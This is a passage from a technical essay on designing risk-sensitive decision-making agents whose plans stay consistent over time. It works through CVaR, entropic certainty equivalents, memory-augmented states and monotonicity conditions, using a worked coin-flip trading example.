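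A principal may care about how widely a year's results could have varied, which gives an agent acting for that principal some reason to remember the risks it ran. But the agent must also remember possible outcomes that never occurred. Two agents that went through the same events could then behave differently because they had faced different risks, which makes them hard to audit.

Neither side's position justifies the trading program's behavior, though. After a loss, Machina's rule requires the program to follow the whole plan it originally preferred, which means accepting the flip.

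### Why CVaR breaks its own plans

An agent can break its plans even if its risk setting never changes. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% or the worst half. It is popular in finance, where it is also called expected shortfall, and in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning.

Suppose the trading program has a CVaR objective at the 50% level and faces the same two coins. If it always accepts the flip, the worst half of its totals are −20 and 0, with a mean of −10. Accepting only after a win or never accepting also gives −10. Its best plan is to accept only after a loss, which makes the worst half −20 and 2, with a mean of −9. But if it applies the same 50% rule to what remains after a loss, the worst half of the flip is −10 and refusing is worth 0, so it refuses, contrary to its plan.

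When the program makes its plan, every outcome that follows a loss is in the worst half, so it values the flip after a loss at its plain mean, +1. Once the loss has happened, it counts only the worse half of those outcomes, which is a much more cautious standard.

To carry out its original plan, the program would have to change its risk level as events unfold. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) computes these levels for CVaR and for a wider family of measures that average CVaRs at different levels. For CVaR, the new level is the probability, given what has happened so far, that the final outcome will be among those the original plan counted as the worst. In the example, it is 100% after a loss, which makes the program risk-neutral, and 0% after a win, which makes it consider only the worst case. A program with a fixed goal would therefore look less risk-averse after losses and more risk-averse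 after wins. If a designer tried to stabilise the program by fixing its risk level at 50%, it would start departing from its plans.

Moghimi and Ku warn that applying a fixed risk measure at each step often produces overly conservative policies, and that these policies optimise neither the risk of the whole episode nor a properly defined step-by-step risk. They find a policy by other means and use the changing levels only to interpret it, because Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that earlier methods for finding the best policy from such levels were unreliable.

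The problem extends beyond small examples. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that when an institution re-evaluates a tail measure over time, the risk it assigns to a position tomorrow can contradict the risk it assigns today, even without new information. The paper uses the entropic formula instead.

### The theorem that singles out the entropic formula

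There is a precise sense in which the entropic formula is the only choice. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, consider bounded payoffs in a setting where a fresh, continuous random draw arrives at each date. They state their theorem for risk measures, which are certainty equivalents with the sign reversed. In terms of certainty equivalents, they assume the following:

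- A payoff of zero is worth zero.
- Adding an amount that the agent already knows raises the value by exactly that amount.
- A payoff that is at least as high in every case is worth at least as much.
- At the start, two payoffs with the same probability distribution have the same value. This is law invariance.
- A possible loss, however small or unlikely, has a negative value if nothing offsets it.
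- The value at the start equals the value, at the start, of the payoff's own later certainty equivalents: CE₀(X) = CE₀(CEₜ(X)) for every date t. This is time consistency.

All of these hold together if and only if there is one number θ, the same at every date, such that

CEₜ(X) = −(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θX) | what the agent knows at t]

θ can be negative, and its limits are 0 (the mean payoff) and ∞ (the worst possible payoff). If the measure must also never penalise diversification, θ cannot be negative. If doubling every payoff must also double the value, only the two limits remain. CVaR has both of these properties, so it can be time-consistent only at the 100% level, where it equals the mean, or in the limit of 0%, where it equals the worst case.

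The entropic formula passes because applying it at the later date involves a logarithm, and applying it again at the start involves an exponential that undoes the logarithm. This leaves an average of averages, which is the overall average of exp(−θX). The cancellation works only if θ is the same at both dates.

One disputable assumption is that an agent must value known amounts one for one. Without it, Kupper and Schachermayer show that, under slightly stronger monotonicity and continuity conditions, any increasing utility function works if the agent never changes it. The trading program with logarithmic utility is an example. Starting with 60 in its account, it accepts the flip after a win and refuses it after a loss, as the program with the moving θ does. Unlike that program, it planned to do so, because at the start accepting only after a win is worth a final balance of 59.22 to it, while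 always accepting is worth 59.10.

The theorem assumes that later certainty equivalents on a branch depend only on payoffs within that branch. Machina disputes this assumption, so the theorem cannot settle his disagreement with Hammond.

The program with the moving θ satisfies every assumption on the list except time consistency. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) examines this type of agent, whose coefficient may depend on the date and everything the agent has learned so far. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016) summarises the result that the entropic measure is time-consistent in the full sense if and only if the coefficient is constant. Therefore, if an agent's coefficient responds to its reward history and the agent values total reward with its current coefficient, it cannot be sure of keeping its plans.

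The direction in which the coefficient can move determines which mistakes the agent can make. If the coefficient can only rise, the agent never turns down a prospect today that it is certain to accept tomorrow, but it may accept one today that it is certain to reject tomorrow. If the coefficient can only fall, the reverse is true. An agent whose coefficient moves both ways, like the one in Haskell's example, can make both mistakes.

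The trading program's plan fails the theorem's last condition by a wide margin. With θ = 0.005 throughout, always accepting is worth 0.448. If the program instead works backwards, using θ = 0.02 for the flip after a loss, always accepting is worth about −0.024, while accepting only after a win is still worth 0.081. A program that valued its plans recursively would choose to accept only after a win and would carry out that plan.

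## Put the relevant past into the agent's state

To value its plans backwards, the trading program must be able to compute, during planning, which θ it will have after each outcome. The state it plans with must therefore include whatever determines θ. An augmented state is the ordinary state of the environment plus a summary of the past that the agent's preferences depend on. With two coins, the summary is a single bit that records whether the first coin won or lost.

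### The two coins, valued backwards

The program works backward from the end and values each branch using the θ it will have on that branch. Winning and then accepting is worth 10.698, while losing is worth −10.200 if the program then accepts and −10 if it refuses. The program then applies the entropic formula, with its starting θ of 0.005, to these branch values instead of the final totals.

Accept only after a win: −200 ln[½ exp(−0.005 × 10.698) + ½ exp(0.005 × 10)] ≈ 0.081

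Always accept: −200 ln[½ exp(−0.005 × 10.698) + ½ exp(0.005 × 10.200)] ≈ −0.024

Never accepting is still worth −0.250, but accepting only after a loss drops to −0.355. The program now plans to refuse after a loss, so it would no longer buy the binding contract that the trader sold it for 0.36, and would instead pay up to 0.105 to avoid such a contract.

The drawback of this agreement between the earlier and later selves is that the program can assign different values to the same totals with the same odds. If a single draw decided its total from always accepting, the program would still value that draw at 0.448. When it sees the first coin before the second, the value is −0.024. Changing the order of the coins also changes the value. If the program had to take the +12 or −10 flip first and the ±10 coin second, the value would be 0.055.

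The program's ranking now meets the time consistency condition in Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem but violates law invariance, because it no longer depends only on the distribution of total reward. The program would give up as much as 0.367 in reward to swap its best plan for the single draw, in effect to avoid learning the first coin's result until both have landed. A principal who cares only about the total could have had the same odds without giving up any reward if the program had accepted after a loss.

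### Haskell's construction

Haskell works out when this repair is possible in general and how much of the past it needs. His agent ranks pairs, each consisting of a history and a plan for the remaining time. A plan specifies what the agent consumes after every possible sequence of later states, where "consumption" can stand for any kind of reward. The agent can compare the same plan after a traumatic history and after an elating one. It needs such comparisons because an earlier self has to weigh outcomes in branches with different histories against each other. No agent can choose its past, so a tester can't infer these comparisons from the agent's choices, and the designer has to supply them.

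In plain words, the axioms are:

- The agent can rank any two pairs, and its rankings are transitive.
- Its rankings are continuous, so a tiny change in past rewards or in the plan never makes the value jump.
- If one plan's continuation is at least as good as another's in every next state, and consumption now is the same, the whole plan is at least as good now. This is dynamic consistency.
- In the last period, its rankings agree with a given value for each complete history.
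- More consumption now is better, provided that everything afterwards is equally good.
- How it ranks future risks does not depend on what it is consuming at that moment.

The continuity axiom rules out sharp thresholds. The agent that must reach a total of 10 violates it if rewards can take any value, because a total of 9.99 is worth 0 and a total of 10 is worth 1. The last axiom means that what the agent consumes in one step can change its attitude to risk only from the next step on. A designer who wants a loss to affect this attitude immediately has to record the loss in the state the agent observes at the start of the step.

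Haskell's dynamic consistency is also slightly weaker than the formal condition given earlier, because it allows an agent to be indifferent now between two plans even if it will later strictly prefer one of them.

He adds a technical assumption that every risky continuation has some sure continuation that is equally good, with a value between the worst and best outcomes. He then proves that the agent's utility has the form

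U(h, f) = W(h, c, M(h, u′))

Here h is the history, f is the plan and c is what the plan gives the agent now. The list u′ contains the utility of the rest of the plan in each possible next state, calculated with the preferences the agent will have in that state. The risk aggregator M turns this list into one certainty equivalent, and the time aggregator W combines it with c. In the trading program, W is addition and M is the entropic formula with the θ produced by the history.

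A designer can also start by choosing a memory, a rule for updating it, and the functions W and M. The recursion then generates dynamically consistent preferences, so the designer does not need to check the consistency and separability axioms one by one.

### How much of the past to keep

After 20 rounds with two outcomes each, there are 1,048,576 possible histories. Haskell merges two histories of the same length if they meet three conditions:

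1. The environment is in the same state after both.
2. Every plan for the future has the same value after both.
3. If the same consumption and the same next state follow both, the longer histories also meet these conditions.

Condition 2 requires more than identical choices. Suppose a loss lowered the value of every future plan by 1 without changing their order. The agent would make the same choices with or without the loss, but an earlier self comparing the two branches would still have to account for the difference in value. Condition 3 ensures that the agent can update its summary from the old summary and the latest step, without the history it has discarded.

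The groups of merged histories are the states of the new problem. Haskell proves that this is the smallest memory that works. Once its unreachable values are dropped, any other state that supports a recursion for the same utilities also distinguishes any two histories that belong to different groups.

How much this reduces the number of cases depends on what determines θ. If θ depends only on the latest outcome, the million histories fall into 2 groups. If it depends only on the number of losses, they fall into 21. But in the earlier example, the program averages its old confidence with the latest outcome at equal weights, so each of the 1,048,576 histories leaves a different confidence. If θ always falls as confidence rises and some risk still lies ahead, no two histories can be merged, even though the program stores only one number.

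Rounding the program's confidence to two decimals after every step limits it to at most 101 values. As long as the program uses the rounded figure for both planning and acting, it is still exactly consistent, though its preferences differ slightly from those of the unrounded program.

Even the smallest memory in Haskell's sense can hold more than the agent needs to act well, because it has to preserve the value of every conceivable plan, including plans the environment never offers. For agents with one fixed ranking that guarantees an optimal policy, Colaço Carr and colleagues give a test of whether a way of summarizing the past keeps enough information to act well. It does if and only if all histories of the same length with the same summary have at least one optimal action in common.

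The same reasoning applies to the trading program. It accepts the earlier flip of +20 or −10 at either value of θ, so it could act correctly there without remembering the first coin. It would still need both values of θ to calculate what its plan was worth, and it would need to remember the first coin again if someone offered it a worse flip.

### Planning on the smaller state

With x for the augmented state and x′ for the next one, the agent plans by solving

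J(x) = max over c of W(x, c, M(x, J(x′)))

starting from the last period. This is the Bellman equation of ordinary reinforcement learning with W and M in place of a sum and an average. Haskell proves that an agent that picks a maximising c in every state has a policy that no other policy can beat from any history, even a policy with access to the full past. The plan is therefore still optimal when its later steps come due.

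This requires that the agent's options depend only on the augmented state, vary continuously with it, and form a closed, bounded set. The first requirement is easy to overlook. Signing a contract to take the afternoon flip may not change the program's preferences, but it does change its options, so the state has to include the contract too.

Haskell's paper, a preprint from July 2026, covers a narrow setting. The horizon and the number of environment states are both finite. The agent decides what to consume, but its decisions never affect which state comes next, whereas in most reinforcement learning problems they do. The designer must also know the agent's preferences. The paper specifies a consistent agent and gives a way to calculate what that agent should do in small problems, but it has no learning algorithm or experiments.

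### Separating belief from taste

Haskell also gives conditions for splitting the memory into a part that enters only M, which he calls belief, and a part that enters only W, which he calls taste. The belief part includes a moving θ, and he admits that it might better be called "the belief/risk-evaluation state". The taste part covers how much the agent enjoys what it has now and how it weighs the present against the future. Anyone who wants to audit the odds separately from θ has to store the odds and θ as two variables inside M.

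The split requires two conditions. First, the set of possible memories must be the same in every state of the environment, so that it makes sense to ask what a given memory would do in a different state. An agent that remembers its losses during a market crash and forgets them all on recovery violates this condition. Second, any two different memories must differ in their present effect on M or W. If a loss raises θ only two steps later, the agent has to remember the loss before it affects either function, which violates the second condition.

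In other cases, one memory does both jobs. Haskell's example of a wealth target sets

θ = θ_max × tanh(κ(m − m*))

where m is current wealth, m* is the target, θ_max limits the size of θ, and κ controls how sharply θ changes near the target. The agent is risk-seeking below the target and risk-averse above it. Suppose the trading program has a target of 100, θ_max = 0.02 and κ = 0.1, and cares about money directly. At a wealth of 90, its θ is about −0.015 and the flip is worth 1.92 to it. At 120, its θ is about 0.019 and the flip is worth −0.16. It stops accepting at about 112.

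This resembles the agent that had to reach 10, except that θ changes here, whereas that agent had one fixed utility function for its final total. The tanh curve is smooth because a sudden switch at the target would violate continuity. In Haskell's full version, wealth also makes current consumption more enjoyable, so it enters both M and W.

In his simpler anxiety example, one number is the agent's estimate of the chance of a disaster and also directly lowers its current utility. If the agent pays to avoid a risk, the payment may reflect pessimism, the unpleasantness of being anxious, or both. A designer could store the number twice and satisfy the formal definition of a separated memory. But the two copies would always be equal, so no test that works through the agent's experience could vary one while holding the other fixed.

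### Keep one goal for the total

A principal who cares only about the total has no reason to accept a ranking that depends on the order of the coins. The alternative is to fix one objective for the total reward and add the reward accumulated so far to the state. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott did this for CVaR in 2011. As Moghimi and Ku explain, the method starts from the identity

CVaR_α(Z) = max over b of { b + (1/α) E[min(Z − b, 0)] }

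where Z is the total and α is the fraction of worst outcomes that count. For a fixed threshold b, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below b. That is an ordinary expected-utility problem, so an ordinary algorithm can solve it once the running total is part of the state. An outer search then finds the best b.

With α at 50%, the trading program abandoned its best plan, which was to accept only after a loss. The best threshold for the two coins is b = 2. After a win, the program has 10. It refuses, because refusing leaves no shortfall, while accepting leads to 22 or 0 and an expected shortfall of 1. After a loss, it has −10. It accepts, because refusing leaves a shortfall of 12, while accepting leads to 2 or −20 and an expected shortfall of 11. The value at the start is still 2 − 2 × (½ × 0 + ½ × 11) = −9, but the program now carries out the plan because it keeps the threshold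 it chose at the start.

If the agent discounts later rewards, the state must also include the current discount factor. For CVaR, the agent can combine the running total and the discount factor into one number, the remaining distance to the threshold divided by the current discount factor. An agent with a fixed θ and no discounting doesn't need the running total, because rewards it has already received shift the value of all its options equally.

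Moghimi and Ku extend the idea to weighted averages of CVaRs, which need many thresholds instead of one. Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current thresholds and recomputing the thresholds from the resulting distribution of totals. They prove that the objective never gets worse from one round to the next, but not that the algorithm reaches the best policy. Searching over all the thresholds would be more thorough, but they consider it impractical.

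In a simulated trading task, Moghimi and Ku compared this approach with an agent that reapplies CVaR at every decision. Over the worst half of outcomes, their agent averaged 0.27 and an existing algorithm built on Bäuerle and Ott's method averaged 0.28, against 0.14 for the agent that reapplied CVaR. Over the worst fifth, that agent did slightly better (−0.17, against −0.21 and −0.27 for the other two), but its mean return was lower. The larger state may hurt performance. On a lunar-landing task, Moghimi and Ku's agent with a risk-neutral setting scored 27 and an ordinary agent scored 33. They think the added state variables are the likely cause, though the gap is within one standard deviation.

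### Apply the same caution at every step

The remaining approach, which needs no memory, works backward to the start, applying a risk measure at each step to the result from the step after it. If the value of the future depends only on the current state, this is a nested Markov risk measure. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, explain that under mild conditions every time-consistent measure must have the nested form. In Haskell's classification, nested Markov measures are the case with an empty memory, so the agent's attitude to risk can vary with the state of the environment but not with past rewards.

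These measures can be very cautious. If the trading program applies the 50% rule separately at each coin, it never accepts. Under that rule, always accepting is worth −20, the worst of the four totals, whereas the mean of the worst half of those totals is −10. With ten fair flips of +12 or −10, accepting them all would be worth only as much as the worst of the 1,024 possible runs. So a nested measure also lacks law invariance, and Moghimi and Ku note that such measures are hard to interpret.

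The same program shows how weak Haskell's consistency axiom can be. At the start, the program is indifferent between never accepting and accepting only after a win, since both are worth −10. After a win, it strictly prefers to refuse. It can still choose a plan and carry it out, but only if it breaks ties at the start in favour of what it will prefer later.

Learning is also harder. An ordinary agent can update its estimate of an average from one outcome at a time, but a certainty equivalent is not an average. Suppose the program has to learn what the flip is worth at θ = 0.02. The certainty equivalent of a single outcome is the outcome itself, so averaging over single observations gives the mean, 1. Applying the formula to pairs of observations and averaging the results gives 0.40. The correct value is −0.20, so with either method the program learns to accept a flip it should refuse.

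This problem can be avoided for some measures. With the entropic formula, the program can average exp(−θX) over many observations and take the logarithm at the end. Ruszczyński and Zhang describe how, with CVaR, the agent can treat the threshold as an extra action and learn from single transitions.

For other measures, they propose to make the small batch part of the goal. The agent draws N possible next states, applies a risk measure to that batch, and takes the average over all such batches as the definition of the value. One version mixes the mean of the batch with its worst member, giving the worst member a weight of κ (a different κ from the one in the wealth target). With pairs, the worst member of a batch of flips averages −4.5, so the flip is worth

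(1 − κ) × 1 + κ × (−4.5) = 1 − 5.5κ

and the program accepts if κ is below about 0.18. The agent can estimate this value without bias from a single pair. But it has to draw both members of the pair from the same starting point, which usually means having a simulator that it can rewind.

Ruszczyński and Zhang prove a bound on their algorithm's regret, its total shortfall against the best policy over K episodes. With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order of

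d^(3/2) × H × N^(H−1) × √K

where d is the number of features that describe each state and action, and H is the number of steps in an episode. The factor N^(H−1) is 512 for pairs over 10 steps and 524,288 over 20 steps. To keep the guaranteed average shortfall per episode the same, each added step requires at least four times as many episodes. This is an upper bound, so actual learning may be much faster, but nobody should rely on the guarantee over a long horizon.

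### Which one to use

All three versions of the program carry out their plans, and they treat the same two coins in three different ways.

| Approach | Added to the state | When it accepts the flip | What learning needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal for the total (50% CVaR) | Running total; discount factor if there is one | Only after a loss | Single transitions, plus a search for the threshold |
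| Nested Markov measure (50% CVaR at each step) | Nothing | Never | Special estimators or repeated draws |
| Recursion with memory (moving θ) | Whatever drives θ | Only after a win | The same as for nested measures, over a larger state |

A designer can't tell from consistency alone which of these is right. The designer can ask what the principal would want after two histories with the same rewards in a different order. If the principal wants the same behaviour after both because only the total matters, the designer should fix one goal for the total and add the running total to the state. This is usually the easiest option to learn, and the agent's behaviour can still depend a good deal on the past, as it does for the program with logarithmic utility.

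A nested measure is suitable if the principal wants a fixed degree of caution at every step, whatever has happened before, and either the horizon is short or the caution per step is mild. Haskell's recursion is worth using only if the principal wants the order or recency of rewards to matter, because the agent then has to learn a value for every combination of environment state and memory. The data it needs may also grow exponentially with the size of θ, since the worst-case result of Bahrami and colleagues concerns recursive valuations with the entropic formula.

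A designer can combine the last two approaches. Ruszczyński and Zhang let the risk measure depend on the state, so the designer could include the program's confidence in the state and make κ fall as confidence rises. Their guarantee would then apply only if the features described the effects of both confidence and the market.

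## Make sure more reward never counts as worse

An agent can carry out every plan it makes and still prefer less reward to more. The earlier agent that grew more cautious after gains did this, but it could refuse the flip. Suppose instead that the trading program must take its flip of +12 or −10 in the next round, just after receiving either nothing or an extra 0.5. As before, its θ is 0.005 if it receives nothing and 0.02 if it receives 0.5, and it values everything recursively.

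After receiving nothing, the program values the flip at 0.698. After receiving 0.5, it values the flip at −0.200, so the reward and the flip together are worth only 0.300. The extra 0.5 lowers the flip's value by 0.898 and leaves the program 0.398 worse off by its own valuation. If the program can influence its rewards, it will leave the 0.5 uncollected, and it would give up as much as 0.398 to avoid receiving it. Its principal, who only wanted more reward, gets less in either case.

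The damage is smaller if the program has more freedom in the next round.

| What the program may do with the flip | Value after receiving nothing | Value after receiving 0.5 | Cost of the extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| It must take the flip | 0.698 | 0.300 | 0.398 |
| It may refuse | 0.698 | 0.500 | 0.198 |
| It may choose its stake | 0.828 | 0.707 | 0.121 |

If the program may refuse the flip, the next round can never be worth less than 0 to it. A rise in θ can then lower that round's value by at most 0.698, which is what the flip was worth. The program therefore always prefers an extra reward of more than 0.698 to no extra reward, however cautious it becomes. If it can choose its stake, it can bet less instead of refusing the flip entirely. But in all three cases, it still prefers no extra reward to an extra reward of 0.5.

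### How fast caution may rise

An extra reward does no harm if it adds at least as much value as the coming gamble loses. By the mean-variance shortcut, receiving r and then facing a gamble is worth

r + mean − (θ(r)/2) × variance

where θ(r) is the risk coefficient after receiving r. One more unit of reward adds 1 to this total and subtracts half the variance times the rise in θ. The total therefore never falls as long as

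rise in θ per unit of reward ≤ 2 / variance

The limit for the flip is 2/121, or about 0.0165 per unit of reward. (This is close to 0.0166, the θ at which the program stops accepting the flip, but only because the flip's mean happens to be 1.) In the example, a reward of 0.5 raises θ by 0.015, which is 0.03 per unit and nearly twice the limit. The extra 0.5 could have raised θ to about 0.0133 without harm.

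The shortcut is unreliable for large stakes, and it can make too steep a rise look safe when a gamble has a rare large loss. A stricter limit of 8 divided by the square of the gamble's range (the distance between its best and worst outcomes) works for the exact entropic formula at any θ, because a payoff with range R cannot have a variance above R²/4, however the agent reweights the odds. A fair coin flip reaches that maximum, so the two limits agree for the program's flip, whose range is 22.

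Both limits depend on what the agent will face next, so a rule that is safe in one environment can fail in another. In Haskell's wealth-target example, with the numbers used earlier, θ rises fastest at the target, by 0.002 per unit of wealth, which is about an eighth of the limit for one flip. If the stakes were three times as large, the flip would pay +36 or −30 and the limit would drop to about 0.0018, below that 0.002. If the program then had to take the flip, it would prefer slightly less money whenever its wealth was very close to the target.

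The limit also drops when the added caution lasts. If the program must take ten flips in a row with θ raised throughout, the losses in value add up, and θ may rise by only about 0.00165 per unit.

A sudden jump in θ is the worst case. If θ goes from 0.005 to 0.02 when the program's total passes 100, then a reward of 0.01 that takes it past 100 leaves it about 0.89 worse off. Haskell's continuity axiom rules out such jumps but does not limit how steep a continuous rise can be.

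### Caution that falls after gains

If θ falls when reward rises, this failure cannot occur. A lower θ never lowers the certainty equivalent of a gamble, so the extra reward adds its face value plus any increase in the certainty equivalent of the coming gamble. Suppose the program has θ = 0.02 after receiving nothing and θ = 0.005 after receiving 0.5. Then receiving nothing is worth −0.200 and receiving 0.5 is worth 1.198.

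If the stakes can be arbitrarily large, 2/variance can be arbitrarily small, so the only rule that is always safe is that caution never rises after gains. Tserenjigmid (2016), in *Essays in Behavioral Decision Theory*, proves a general version of this result. His agent receives one lottery today and another tomorrow. Today's outcome can change how the agent values tomorrow's risks, but not how it values a sure amount. He also requires "dynamic monotonicity", meaning that if lottery X gives at least as good a chance as lottery Y of reaching any given amount, X today followed by some lottery tomorrow must be at least as good as Y today followed by the same lottery.

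One of his examples uses the utility function u(t) = t^μ, where a lower μ means more risk aversion. Suppose μ is 0.5 today. It stays at 0.5 if the agent receives 1 and drops to 0.4 if the agent receives 4. Tomorrow's lottery pays a prize with probability one half and otherwise nothing, and the agent does not discount future rewards.

- With a prize of 100, tomorrow's lottery is worth a sure 25 after receiving 1 and a sure 17.7 after receiving 4. Adding up the square roots gives 1 + 5 = 6 and 2 + 4.2 = 6.2, so the agent still prefers to receive 4.
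- With a prize of 400, the lottery is worth 100 or 70.7. The totals are 1 + 10 = 11 and 2 + 8.4 = 10.4, so the agent would rather receive 1.

The preference reverses at a prize of about 158. Tserenjigmid proves that under dynamic monotonicity, a form of continuity, and a condition called "nontriviality", an agent can never be more risk-averse after a higher outcome of a lottery than after a lower one. Nontriviality requires that if history changes the value of any lottery, it changes the value of some other lottery by an arbitrarily large amount. In his main examples, this means utility has no upper limit.

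He argues that the result depends mostly on dynamic monotonicity, because nontriviality treats good and bad histories alike. But nontriviality matters a great deal for artificial agents, whose rewards are usually bounded. The slope condition shows that when stakes are bounded, an agent can become more cautious after gains and still be monotone, as long as its caution rises slowly enough.

People often seem to change in the safe direction, taking more risk after gains and less after losses. Tserenjigmid describes an experiment by Thaler and Johnson (1990) in which 77% of subjects who had just won $15 accepted an even chance of winning or losing $4.50. Only 44% gambled when the choice was between a sure $15 and an even chance of $19.50 or $10.50, with no earlier win. After a loss of $4.50, 32% preferred a one-in-three chance of $15 to a sure $5, compared with 57% when the loss was already included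 in the amounts. The final amounts were the same within each pair, so differences in wealth can't explain the results.

Making an agent less cautious as its rewards grow is safe only if it judges those rewards against a fixed standard. Suppose θ is 0.02 whenever the latest reward is lower than the one before it, and 0.005 otherwise. The program receives either 0 or 0.5, then a sure 0.3, and then must take the flip. If it starts with 0, its rewards have gone up, so it values the flip at 0.698 and the whole sequence at 0.998. If it starts with 0.5, its rewards have gone down, so it values the flip at −0.200 and the whole sequence at 0.600. The extra 0.5 has again lowered the sequence's value by 0.398, because it raised the standard for the next reward.

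### When the agent's own valuation decides what is disappointing

An agent can also judge each result against what it could have expected. *History-dependent risk attitude* (Dillenberger and Rozen, 2015) models an agent that faces compound lotteries, in which the prize of one lottery can be a ticket for another. The agent values these lotteries backwards, starting from the last draw. It classifies each result as elating if the value of what it has drawn is above a threshold, and as disappointing if the value is below it. Its risk attitude depends on the sequence of elations and disappointments so far.

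They prove that this model is equivalent to two patterns in the agent's behaviour. The agent is more risk-averse after a disappointment than after an elation (the reinforcement effect), and early results influence its risk attitude more than later ones (the primacy effect).

These patterns follow from a requirement of internal consistency, not from assumptions about psychology. Whether a draw is elating depends on its value, its value depends on the agent's θ after the draw, and that θ depends on whether the draw was elating. The valuation is therefore consistent only if each draw still fits its label when it is valued using the θ that the label produces.

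Suppose a fair coin decides whether the program gets its flip of +12 or −10 (heads) or a sure 0.3 (tails). The threshold is the certainty equivalent of the whole lottery, which always lies between the values of the two branches, so heads is elating if the flip is worth more than 0.3 and disappointing if it is worth less. Suppose also that the program violates the first pattern, with θ = 0.02 after an elation and θ = 0.005 after a disappointment.

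1. If the program labels heads elating, its θ becomes 0.02 and the flip is worth −0.200. That is less than 0.3, so heads was not elating.
2. If it labels heads disappointing, its θ becomes 0.005 and the flip is worth 0.698. That is more than 0.3, so heads was not disappointing.

Neither label is consistent, so the program cannot value the lottery. The same problem arises whenever the agent would value some gamble less after an elation than after a disappointment, because a lottery can always be built with a sure amount between the two values. To avoid the contradiction, the agent must value every gamble at least as highly after an elation as after a disappointment.

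If the two values of θ are swapped, an elated program values the flip at 0.698 and a disappointed one values it at −0.200. Each value is consistent with its label, so the designer has to decide which label the program uses. The whole lottery is worth about 0.50 under the elated label and about 0.05 under the disappointed one.

The example needs one more draw to explain the primacy effect. Heads now leads to a second lottery instead of the flip. This lottery gives a half-size flip (+6 or −5) with probability 98%, +12 with probability 1%, and −10 with probability 1%. Tails still pays 0.3. The half-size flip is worth 0.424 at θ = 0.005 and 0.198 at θ = 0.02.

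Suppose the program is elated after heads, with θ = 0.005. It values an even chance of +12 or −10 at 0.698, which is more than it values the half-size flip. The rare outcomes therefore raise the threshold slightly above the flip's value, and drawing the flip is a disappointment. If the program is instead disappointed after heads, with θ = 0.02, it values the same even chance at −0.200. The rare outcomes then lower the threshold slightly below the flip's value, so drawing the flip is an elation.

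If the latest result matters most instead, θ could be 0.02 after an elation followed by a disappointment and 0.005 after a disappointment followed by an elation. If heads is elating, the second lottery is then worth about 0.21, less than the 0.3 on tails. If heads is disappointing, the second lottery is worth about 0.41, more than 0.3, so again neither label is consistent. The contradiction disappears if the earlier result matters more, because the second lottery is then worth about 0.43 if heads is elating and 0.19 if heads is disappointing.

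This creates a problem for anyone who builds the agent's memory in the usual way, so that its mood depends mostly on recent results. It may also be wrong about people. Tserenjigmid notes that Malmendier and Nagel (2011) found that recent stock market experience affected people's willingness to take financial risks more than experience early in life did.

A designer can avoid the circularity. Haskell's "confidence" depends on good and bad states of the environment, which do not depend on how the agent values anything, so it can give the latest state the most weight without contradiction. The asset-pricing model in Tserenjigmid's thesis has a similar rule, which multiplies a measure of caution by a constant below 1 after each good state and divides it by the same constant after each bad one. Caution then depends only on the number of good states minus the number of bad ones. With his constant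 of 0.97, though, 100 more bad states than good ones would raise caution to about 21 times its starting level, so an artificial agent with this rule would need an upper limit.

Consistent labels do not make the agent monotone either, since raising a prize can still lower a lottery's value. In the first lottery, suppose θ is 0.005 after an elation and 0.02 after a disappointment, and the agent labels heads elating whenever it can. If tails pays 0.6, heads can be elating, and the whole lottery is worth about 0.65. If tails pays 0.8, the flip can no longer be worth more than the tails prize, so heads has to be disappointing. The whole lottery is then worth only about 0.30, and the agent would give up some reward to have the smaller prize instead.

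A different rule for choosing labels only changes where the problem occurs. Heads must be elating when tails pays less than −0.200 and disappointing when tails pays more than 0.698. The label has to change somewhere in between, and at that point a tiny increase in the tails prize lowers the lottery's value by about 0.45. Tserenjigmid also notes that Dillenberger and Rozen's model violates monotonicity, and he built his own model around monotonicity instead. In their model, all the reward comes at the end, so the agent reacts to news about what it will get, whereas his agent reacts to the outcomes of lotteries it has already played.

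### Plain and compensated monotonicity

Haskell includes an axiom that more consumption now is better, but his construction still allows the failure described at the start of this section. The axiom is a compensated form of monotonicity, which compares a higher reward now with a lower one only when the futures that follow are equally good in every next state, judged by the preferences the agent will have there. Plain monotonicity keeps the future plan the same and lets its value change.

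The program that avoids the extra 0.5 satisfies the compensated axiom. To make the futures equally good, a tester would have to add 0.898 to both outcomes of the flip after the program receives 0.5. The flip would then give +12.898 or −9.102 and be worth 0.698 even at θ = 0.02, and the program would prefer to receive the 0.5. The original example includes no such compensation, so the axiom does not apply.

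Haskell gives a sensible reason for the weaker requirement. In models of habit, consuming more today can raise the standard by which a person judges tomorrow's consumption, so a person could reasonably turn down a luxury. But if the reward measures what a principal wants, the designer should insist on plain monotonicity, because the principal gets nothing in return when the agent gives up reward to avoid becoming more cautious.

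However, if the extra 0.5 is also evidence that the coin lands tails more often than the program expected, the program may be right to value the next round less. Plain monotonicity only compares prospects with everything else equal, and here the program's belief has changed too.

A designer can build plain monotonicity into Haskell's recursion without checking every possible plan. It is enough to put the agent's possible memories in order from worse to better, such that:

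- the agent values any given current reward and set of future values at least as highly with a better memory;
- a better memory is still at least as good after the same reward and the same next state;
- more reward never leads to a worse memory.

Under these conditions, more reward never lowers the value of any plan, which can be proved by working backwards from the last period. A program whose θ falls as its accumulated reward grows satisfies them if it orders its memories by that total. The program that compares each reward with the previous one doesn't satisfy them, because a high reward raises the standard for the next one. The conditions are stricter than necessary, since they also exclude a slow rise in caution that the slope condition would allow. If caution does rise slowly, the designer has to check the size of the rise against the risks the agent may face.

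### What a stronger requirement leaves

Bommier and colleagues use a stronger requirement, monotonicity with respect to statewise dominance. If, in every state of the world, the agent likes one plan's stream of rewards at least as much as another's, it must like the first plan at least as much overall. They consider an infinite horizon and temporal lotteries, which specify what the agent receives and when it learns each outcome. The preferences must also be recursive, with the same rule in every period.

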